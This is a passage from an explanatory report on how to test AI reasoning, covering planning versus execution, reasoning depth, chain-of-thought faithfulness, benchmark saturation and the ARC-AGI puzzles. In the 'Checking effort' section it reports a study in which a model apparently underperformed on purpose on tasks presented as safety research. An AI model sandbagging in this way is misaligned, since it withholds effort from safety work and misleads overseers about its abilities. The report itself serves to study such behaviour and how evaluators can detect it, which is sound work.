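Testers can narrow down the cause further by also asking for the result of each step. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and requires it to write the new position after every move. A wrong move means the model chose badly, while a right move followed by a wrong position means it lost track of the disks. Similarly, the town could ask for the number of free beds after each bus trip and find the first wrong count.

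The claim about fundamental barriers has not held up well. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* pointed out at the time that many limits reported in earlier papers had faded as models grew. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 30 blocks or fewer in Blocks World, but by April 2026, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) had found that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently produced highly efficient plans for such puzzles. Long lists of moves remained difficult for longer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, attributes the collapse on Tower of Hanoi to models losing track of the position.

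### Comparing stated reasons with choices

Sometimes a model works out the right choice and then makes a different one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened with Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google.

They used a game in which the model can press any of several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A well-known method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far. The bonus is larger for buttons that the player has seldom pressed. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

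Schmied and colleagues told the model to write down this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it still pressed the best button it had already tried (58%) more often than the one it had just identified (21%). The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but the gap is large either way.

Researchers would have missed the model's understanding of the method if they had graded only its button presses, and its poor play if they had graded only its explanations.

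In a further experiment, the model had to try every button once at the start, and it then did almost as well as a program that follows UCB exactly. It could therefore use information about the buttons well once it had it, but rarely collected it unprompted. Schmied and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the model with rewards from the game, which made them try more buttons. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share they tried from 50% to 70%.

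Gemma2 is an old and fairly small model, but stronger ones have shown a similar gap. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 often kept returning to the same pages. In nearly all of these cases they noted the repetition in their written reasoning, but in many runs they kept alternating between neighbouring pages until they reached the step limit.

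Written reasons are useful evidence, but they may not describe the process that produced a choice. Testers can therefore grade the reasons and the choices separately, without assuming that one caused the other. The town could ask its adviser how long each road will stay open and then which road the buses should take. If the adviser's estimates are accurate and favour the hill road, but it recommends the bridge, it has made a bad recommendation despite forecasting well.

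### Fixing the tools and the harness

A code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs, would have made Apple's version of Tower of Hanoi trivial, so Shojaee and colleagues deliberately left tools out. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and software would hide whether the students understand the method.

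In a reply quoted by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and internet access. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system. They point out that a model is difficult to separate from its harness in practice, and that the human brain also consists of connected parts with different functions.

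They admit that web search turns a test of memory into a test of searching. They offer no general solution and want testers to decide about tools separately for each test.

The harness can matter even more than a single tool. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used fairly small models that don't write out long reasoning. Their harness prompts a model for one move at a time in a fresh conversation and repeats the prompt until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format.

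If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 34% of the time. With k = 4, it would succeed about 99% of the time. Voting adds no knowledge to the models, but the system makes far fewer mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues studied only execution and took the division into steps as given, so their result doesn't show that the system could find that division itself.

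Apple's rule and the rule of Burnell and colleagues answer different questions. Testing without tools shows what the model can do by itself, while testing the whole system shows what a user will get. The town can run both tests on the same cases. Suppose the adviser produces a correct bus timetable 20% of the time by itself, 25% when the town supplies a method and 85% when it has a spreadsheet instead. In that case, the adviser already knew roughly what to do and mainly needed a reliable way to keep count.

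A spreadsheet stores numbers, but a program that finds the best timetable would do the adviser's planning for it. If the adviser succeeded only with such a program, the town would have learned that the adviser can use a planner, but not that it can plan. Testers should therefore ask which part of the work each tool takes over. They should also keep the harness the same when comparing models, and the model the same when comparing harnesses.

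### Checking effort

A system that doesn't try can get the same score as one that lacks the ability. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, but about 16% on matched tasks presented as research to make AI more capable. Because the tasks were matched, a lack of coding ability doesn't explain the difference.

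It isn't always easy to tell whether a model failed to think a problem through or failed to carry out the solution. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested at Apple wrote less reasoning as they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed, and the researchers took this as a sign of a limit in the models' reasoning. Lawsen thought the models decided to stop because the answer would be too long. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same decline when they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer can't be the whole reason. They suggest that the model in some way recognized that it could not solve the puzzle.

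Testers can check for low effort by giving the same task with a different stated purpose, or by asking explicitly for a complete answer. They can also count refusals and early stops separately from wrong answers. For example, the town might present half of its timetable requests as a drill and half as a real emergency, with the same buses and shelters in both. If the drill timetables are worse, the emergency timetables are the better guide to what the adviser can do.

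Even after these checks, a failure shows only that the system didn't succeed under the conditions the testers tried. A success on new problems is much stronger evidence, because a system making little effort doesn't produce correct timetables. A failure can also have several causes at once, so the explanations below are starting points for further tests.

| Failure pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
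|---|---|---|
| The system fails alone but succeeds with the plan supplied | It did not find the plan | Whether it finds plans for smaller or unfamiliar cases |
| It has the plan, starts correctly and goes wrong later | Execution errors | Whether it chose a wrong step or lost track of the position |
| It has the plan and fails at the first step | It misunderstood the instructions or can't do a single step | Each kind of step separately |
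| It can't list every step but writes a program that works | It can state a method but not carry it out at length | Whether it remembered the program, using a puzzle with new rules |
| Its answer is correct as far as it goes, then stops | An output limit, or a choice to stop | A request for the rest, a few steps at a time |
| It explains the right choice and makes another | A gap between knowing and doing | Reasons and choices, with separate grades |
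| It succeeds only with a certain tool or harness | It lacked something that the tool or harness provides | Which part of the work the tool or harness takes over |
| Its score changes with the stated purpose of the task | Low effort or unwillingness | More matched tasks, with refusals counted separately |
| Every system fails on the same item | The item may be impossible or the grading wrong | Whether anyone can produce a valid solution |

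## Measuring reasoning depth

Reasoning depth is the number of dependent inferences a system can chain before it fails. It is different from the total number of inferences the system makes. Suppose a town's flood adviser works out the flow at a bridge, uses the flow to work out the water level, and compares that level with the heights of 40 streets. It makes 42 inferences, but the depth is only three because the 40 comparisons don't depend on each other.

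The depth of a problem has an exact definition. Every fact in the question has depth 0, and

depth of a conclusion = 1 + the greatest depth among the statements it follows from.

If several routes lead to the answer, the shallowest one sets the problem's depth, since a system may find it. A system's depth is the greatest problem depth at which it answers reliably.

A report on 400 streets takes more words than a report on 40, but it doesn't require deeper reasoning. A system that doesn't know how high Mill Lane lies will fail a one-step question about it for lack of knowledge, so the failure doesn't measure its reasoning depth. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also separates depth from breadth. Its depth task requires a model to follow k links from item to item without writing anything down. Its breadth task requires the model to consider a whole network of dependencies before it writes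 the first word of its answer.

### Generating the problems

Testers need problems whose depth they know. Several kinds are suitable:

- A multi-hop question joins separate facts. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon.
- A logic grid gives clues about, say, who lives in which house. A program has to solve the puzzle and count the deductions in the longest chain, because the number of clues doesn't determine the depth.
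- In a nested proof, the theorem depends on a smaller result, which depends on another, and so on.

A program can generate such problems with new names and numbers each time, so a system can't have memorized them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses a generator called iGSM, which writes school-style word problems about things like the number of manatees in each salt marsh. Testers can set how many operations the answer requires. But this count includes operations that don't depend on one another, so it is only an upper limit on depth.

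Ideally, only the number of steps changes from one problem to the next. *SanSi* (2026) adds k irrelevant steps to every problem that needs k steps, so a system can't succeed just by using every sentence. But this makes deeper problems longer, and the extra text may itself cause failures. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) avoids this by keeping the text the same length and varying only how many links the model has to follow. The town could do the same by describing the same 20 sluice gates every time and asking about the gate two, five or ten links downstream.

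Testers also have to check that the system knows each fact on its own, because failing a two-hop question counts against its depth only if it knows both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which models answered both single questions correctly but still failed the two-hop question that joined them.

### Shortcuts and long but shallow problems

A system can sometimes reach the answer without taking the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because it has read many texts that mention both her and that country, or it may guess because that is often the answer. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might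 have appeared together in the training data.

Testing models on invented facts rules out such shortcuts more thoroughly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts. The models could not combine two of these facts without written steps, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Models seem to use facts learned in this extra training less well than facts from their original training. Tests with invented facts may therefore underestimate reasoning depth, while tests with real facts may overestimate it because they allow more shortcuts.

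Another option is to put all the facts in the question. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of possible answers for each hop, repeated the tables and the question several times, and required an immediate answer. The model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, but it only had to match entries between tables, which is easier than recalling facts.

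The structure of a problem can also contain a shortcut. Suppose each sluice gate is in either the same position as the gate before it or the opposite position. To tell whether the last gate matches the first, a system can count the opposites and check whether the total is odd. It can count in any order, so a chain of ten gates doesn't require ten dependent steps. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* includes a puzzle, called Rule 110, with no known efficient general shortcut of this kind. Each digit in a row of zeros and ones changes according to its own value and its neighbours' values, and the model has to predict the row after t rounds.

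Long solutions can require only shallow reasoning. In the 200-move River Crossing puzzle that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved, the boat holds four people, so the same short routine works for pair after pair and most moves need no new idea. The number of moves doesn't show how far ahead a system had to reason to find the routine.

### A curve instead of an average

The result of a depth test should be a curve that shows accuracy at each number of steps. Suppose two systems answer 100 questions about sluice gates at each of five depths:

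| Steps required | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| System B | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 50% |

*SanSi* counts a model as holding depth k if it gets at least 75% right at every depth up to k. By that rule, A holds depth 4 and B doesn't hold depth 2, so A is the better choice if the town's questions take up to four steps. But B's accuracy falls very little as the chains get longer. Its errors at two steps probably have a cause other than depth, such as misreading the names of the gates, and B might hold a greater depth than A if somebody fixed that. The two models have the same average, so comparing averages would miss these differences.

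*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a real test, which varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 while keeping the content of each task the same. In one task, models tracked the changing values of seven variables. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 30.0% and DeepSeek's chat model 31.3%. Gemini scored higher at five steps, with 55% to DeepSeek's 38%, but lower at 35 steps, with 23% to DeepSeek's 30%. Each score for a given number of steps comes from only 40 problems and could be off by 12 to 16 points, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

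The same benchmark shows that depth on one kind of problem doesn't carry over to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 55% of the variable problems right at 50 steps. In a task about alliances and rivalries among ten people, it got 35% at five steps and 5% at ten, and the other four models did worse. A "step" in that task is much bigger, because one new alliance can change the conclusions about many of the 45 pairs of people. Step counts can therefore be compared only within one kind of task. All five models were fairly old by 2026, and none was a specialized reasoning model.

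Chapra and colleagues also checked the intermediate steps and found that 14.5% of the correct answers came after a wrong step. Some were probably lucky guesses. A test that grades only final answers can therefore overestimate depth, especially if there are few possible answers.

### With and without written reasoning

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many dependent calculations it can do before the token appears. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from that result when it produces the next token. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. They test how much depth the writing adds by giving a model the same problems twice, once with room to write and once with an instruction to answer immediately.

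*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems with and without written steps, using the number of equations as a rough measure of depth. Without written steps, accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With written steps, it stayed between 82% and 88%.

Depth with writing and depth without it are different quantities, and a system can improve in one without the other. They also multiply. If a model can make h hops for each step it writes, and it writes n steps, it can in principle reach a depth of

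h × n.

A model that makes two hops at a time could therefore go twice as deep with the same amount of writing.

Large models can now answer some two-hop and three-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so the tester started the answer for it and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes wrote out reasoning that the tester couldn't see.

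Those scores include help from filler, which here meant counting from 1 to 300 after the question. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes from its theorems that filler can't get a model past the limit on what it can do without a written chain. These findings are compatible if filler lets a model do more work in parallel, such as recalling several facts at once, without lengthening the longest chain of steps it can complete.

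Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, rated math problems by how long people take to solve them. Without written steps, Opus 4.5 had an even chance of solving problems that would take a typical participant in an American mathematics competition about 3.5 minutes, and this time had been doubling every nine months. The human times are rough because an AI model estimated them, and they measure general difficulty rather than the number of reasoning steps.

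Tests from autumn 2026 found that smaller models still do much worse when they can't write out their reasoning. In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), open models with 27 billion parameters correctly answered 62–70% of the items that needed reasoning when they had to decide in one pass. Each model in the comparison did 21 to 38 points better on items that didn't need reasoning. Starting from a model with extra training in reasoning didn't close the gap, apparently because the model uses that training only when it writes out its reasoning.

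*Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that includes the depth and breadth tasks, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch. All of them could give a person's birth year at least 99% of the time. When they first had to identify an intermediate person without writing anything, only the largest models reached about 50%, and most were close to guessing. Putting 500 tokens of unrelated text before the question removed most of the largest models' advantage.

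Some designs can think for longer without writing. SanSi, described in the paper of the same name, sends its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. On puzzles about chains of liars, it solved chains up to depth 3 with one loop, 6 with two and 11 with four, although its training included no chain longer than eight. Testers of such a model need to report the number of loops as well as the amount of writing. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring unwritten reasoning by the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. This measure is based on the system's design, so it shows how long an unwritten chain could be, not how long a chain the system can complete correctly.

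### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The steps a system writes out may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if the answer depends on the steps, and the steps include every factor that made a difference to the answer and correctly describe how those factors combined.

Researchers can test part of this by changing a step and seeing how the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in correct solutions by the small open model Gemma-2-9B, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

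The kind of alteration explains little of this difference. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in both cases, the error rate was about 16 times as high on hard arithmetic as on school arithmetic. The written steps therefore had more influence on problems that were harder for the model. A model trained for reasoning followed the altered steps less often. The experiment can show whether the text affects what comes next, but not whether it describes the model's internal calculation.

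In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small programs to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. On questions that mostly need recall, the programs could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before a reader could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the programs' predictions improved gradually as the model wrote, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at nearly the same rate as a reader's.

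Stopping the models once they had settled on an answer cut the text by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also found a point after which further steps no longer affected the answer, and they cut the written reasoning by up to 55%.

Written reasoning helps produce the answer to some extent on hard problems but often very little on easy ones, so counting written steps is a bad way to measure depth. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, the average text was only 50% longer for problems with seven or more equations than for problems with one. The correlation between the number of equations and the length of the text was just 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Comparing accuracy with and without written reasoning avoids this problem, because the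 result depends on the answers and not on whether the text is an accurate record of the reasoning.

### FrontierMath and saturation

Tests of hard reasoning have become much less informative as models have improved. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

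In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4 and solved its last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the ones Epoch AI kept private.

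A benchmark is saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right. Its results then give only a lower limit on what those systems can do. If a system answers 98% of problems correctly at every depth up to 12 steps, the test can't show whether its accuracy would fall at 13 steps or at 100. Two systems that can reason to very different depths may also get the same score on a saturated benchmark.

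FrontierMath tested more than reasoning depth, even when models were failing it. Its problems require specialized knowledge and have no published step counts. Epoch AI also let models search the web and run code in some tests. The rise in scores from 5% to 97.6% is strong evidence that AI systems got better at hard mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from longer chains of inference.

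Generated problems don't run out in the same way, because testers can always add steps. But after hundreds of easy steps, the result can depend more on avoiding small slips in a known method than on finding the method, as happened with Tower of Hanoi. Testers who want more depth also need problems in which each step takes some thought.

### Proofs of open problems

AI systems have also settled open mathematical questions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists several results from 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI followed in August with results on ten more problems.

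An open problem has no published solution to copy, although a system may combine ideas from its training data. If a proof is written for a proof checker such as Lean, testers can also trace which results depend on which and find the longest chain of dependencies. They can't do this with a FrontierMath answer alone.

The chain of reasoning in a finished proof can differ from the one that led to it. The Jacobian conjecture says that a certain kind of map between points always has an inverse of the same kind. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating one determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. That check may be short even if finding the map took a long chain of reasoning, or thousands of short attempts.

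Announced successes also leave out the failures, which are needed to plot a curve. The mathematician Terence Tao made this objection in a 2026 lecture and added that outsiders often don't know what the attempts cost or how much people helped. In response, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% and the other four settled none. This result gives a success rate under known conditions. It doesn't cast doubt on the announced proofs, since the problems were different and the systems might have solved more with a larger budget.

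### Difficulty for people and for machines

A problem can be hard for people without requiring deep reasoning. A FrontierMath problem may be hard for most mathematicians because it uses results from a field they never studied, while a model trained on those results can start from them. Conversely, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) generated problems that were easy for people, if tedious, but that the best models of the time failed to solve. It recommends judging models by the simplest problem they struggle with as well as the hardest one they can solve. Burnell and colleagues likewise want tests to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

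A town's engineer might rank a question about turbulent flow as the hardest on the test and one about a chain of twelve sluice gates as the easiest, even though a system that knows the formula could answer the first in one step and need twelve for the second. To measure depth, the town should order the questions by the number of dependent steps and record the engineer's ratings separately.

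## Measuring abstraction and transfer

An AI flood adviser may have learned every textbook formula and still encounter a river that behaves in a way nobody has described. The adviser would then have to infer the rule from a few observations (abstraction) or adapt something it learned from another kind of problem (transfer).

### Skill and what it cost

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building the solution into the system or by training the system on so many examples that almost nothing in the test is new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests he designed, similarly defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

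His definition depends on three quantities:

- Priors are whatever the system has before it starts on a task that already helps to solve it.
- Experience is the useful information the system gets while it learns the task. A gauge reading that it could have predicted adds nothing.
- Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the training cases leave open. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training cases also passes the test.

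In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over the different courses of training a system might get. Suppose two advisers both reach a skill of 0.9 on a new river, so a test of their forecasts would rate them equal. The generalization difficulty is 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needed experience of 0.2 and the second needed 0.8, the first scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5 and the second scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.5.

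Even a small model can become skilled at a task if it gets enough examples. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues trained a model with 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,600 grid puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples of each puzzle and 77.4% with 24. The far larger language models in the study got only three examples and all scored below 77.4%, so a ranking by final score alone would put the small model first.

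The formula is hard to apply because, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate exactly. Developers also rarely disclose enough about training data for anyone to estimate a model's priors. The definition itself is open to doubt too. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough to justify testing for efficient learning.

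### A grid puzzle in words

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) to limit how much solvers can rely on priors and experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

In one puzzle of that type, the first pair starts with a black grid containing a red four-cell square at the top, a blue six-cell bar in the middle and a green four-cell square at the bottom. In the second grid, only the blue bar is left. Many rules fit this pair, including "keep the largest shape", "keep blue", "delete the squares" and "delete the top and bottom shapes".

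The second pair starts with four shapes, from top to bottom: a yellow bar of five cells, a green square of four, a blue square of four and a red bar of five. Only the two squares remain afterwards. The first three rules fail because the largest shapes are gone, a green shape remains and so do the squares. The fourth rule still works.

The test grid has five shapes. The solver should delete the top and bottom ones and leave the other three exactly where they were, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

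A puzzle is a fair test of abstraction if the solver has never met its rule. But the design controls only the knowledge a puzzle requires, and a system may have much more. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles has priors that a person seeing the test for the first time doesn't have.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

People averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The best program in the 2024 competition reached about 54% on a somewhat harder private set. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on another set of 100 puzzles.

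The high-effort run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12, though much of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task because the foundation counts efficiency as part of intelligence. But cost is a crude stand-in for Chollet's denominator, because it covers the computing a system uses during the test but not the data and training that went into it beforehand.

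ARC-AGI-1 had other problems. ARC Prize concluded that brute-force search through possible programs could solve many of its puzzles, and suspected that its test sets weren't equally hard for people. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but used more complex rules, and ARC Prize included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first ARC-AGI-2 competition attracted 1,455 teams and that the top score was 24%. The winners had trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, so they gained skill through large amounts of training data, as Chollet had described.

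By December 2026 that score looked low. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the year's competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that three other teams passed 85%. These entries had to run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize describes a competition budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one such system, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, works. Several copies of an open language model each write a program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids, and test it on the examples. Another step then inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices, with no single one decisive. A program that reproduces every example is an explicit rule, so this method does involve abstraction, but it starts from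 a trained model with 176 billion parameters. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard. By Chollet's definition, the smaller system might be more impressive, depending on how many puzzles it trained on.

### ARC-AGI-3 and exploring by acting

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial and error what each move does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. That spring GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

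Scores then rose quickly, partly because the harness changed. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a harness that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with OpenAI's. In August, NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting the same model in a different agent system.

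Faisal reports that by early December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness.

| Version | What the solver gets | Human baseline | An early AI score | A recent AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
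| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A few pairs of grids | 64% on average, public evaluation set | 54% in the 2024 competition | 88% (o3, late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Pairs of grids with more complex rules | Every puzzle solved by at least two people | 24% in the 2025 competition | 91.25% (Chen, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | A game without instructions | People can solve every game | Below 1% (spring 2026) | 81.2% standard harness, 100% with an adapter (December 2026) |

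A move in one of these games changes nothing outside the game, so testing is as safe as it was with the simulated patients in Microsoft's diagnosis exercise. But ARC-AGI-3 requires systems to explore by acting, while earlier versions of the test required only finding a rule and giving its result.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason to make the tests interactive, which is that in the real world a system usually has to seek out information. Interactive tests can also measure efficiency better. Earlier versions of ARC-AGI gave every solver the same few examples, so they couldn't show who would have managed with fewer. In a game, testers can count the moves. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

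With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model needed fewer moves, even though it thought harder about each one.

The objection is that the score now mixes abstraction with exploration, memory, goal-setting and planning. A system may fail because it never tried the move that would have revealed the rule, or because it found the rule and forgot it. The harness results suggest that forgetting was a large part of the problem. OpenAI's two settings give the model no information about a game, so the low scores without them must have understated what the model could infer. Other harnesses may supply more of the reasoning. Frieder's system, for example, has its agents test hypotheses in short batches of moves and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas, a method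 of investigation that the model would otherwise have had to come up with.

To isolate abstraction, testers could record one person exploring a game, show every system the recording, and ask each to write down the rules and predict the next few screens. The systems could then play the game themselves. A system that does well with the recording and badly in the game can infer rules but explores poorly. GPT-6 Astra already writes down game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, so testers would have plenty of written rules to grade for some models.

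ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, which is meant to test whether a system can invent new ideas.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A correct grid doesn't prove that a system found the intended rule. ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, makes this easier to check because each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%.

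*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to state the rule as well as give the grid. The models received all 480 test grids once as text, with a digit for each colour, and once as images. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that were intended, those that were unintended but still fitted the examples, and those that were wrong.

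In one puzzle, much like the one above, the top and bottom objects disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 and a human participant both described the rule that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit for their colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but it relied on arbitrary digit labels and produced the wrong grid in the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude chose the second-smallest digit among the rarest ones, which happened to be right.

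The table gives the results at medium reasoning effort, with the models allowed to run Python programs.

| Solver and format | Right answers | Of these, unintended rule | Of these, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
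| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The figures for people's rules leave out the roughly 19% that nobody could classify. The 73% covers only first attempts, which is why it is lower than the 91% from 2023. Gemini and Claude each solved only about 30 image puzzles, so their shares in those rows are rough.

With text, roughly a fifth of the right answers from o3 and Gemini rested on an unintended rule, so accuracy overstated the models' ability to abstract. Accuracy understated that ability with images, where o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. It often understood the change but failed to produce the right grid. The same gap between finding a method and carrying it out appeared with Tower of Hanoi.

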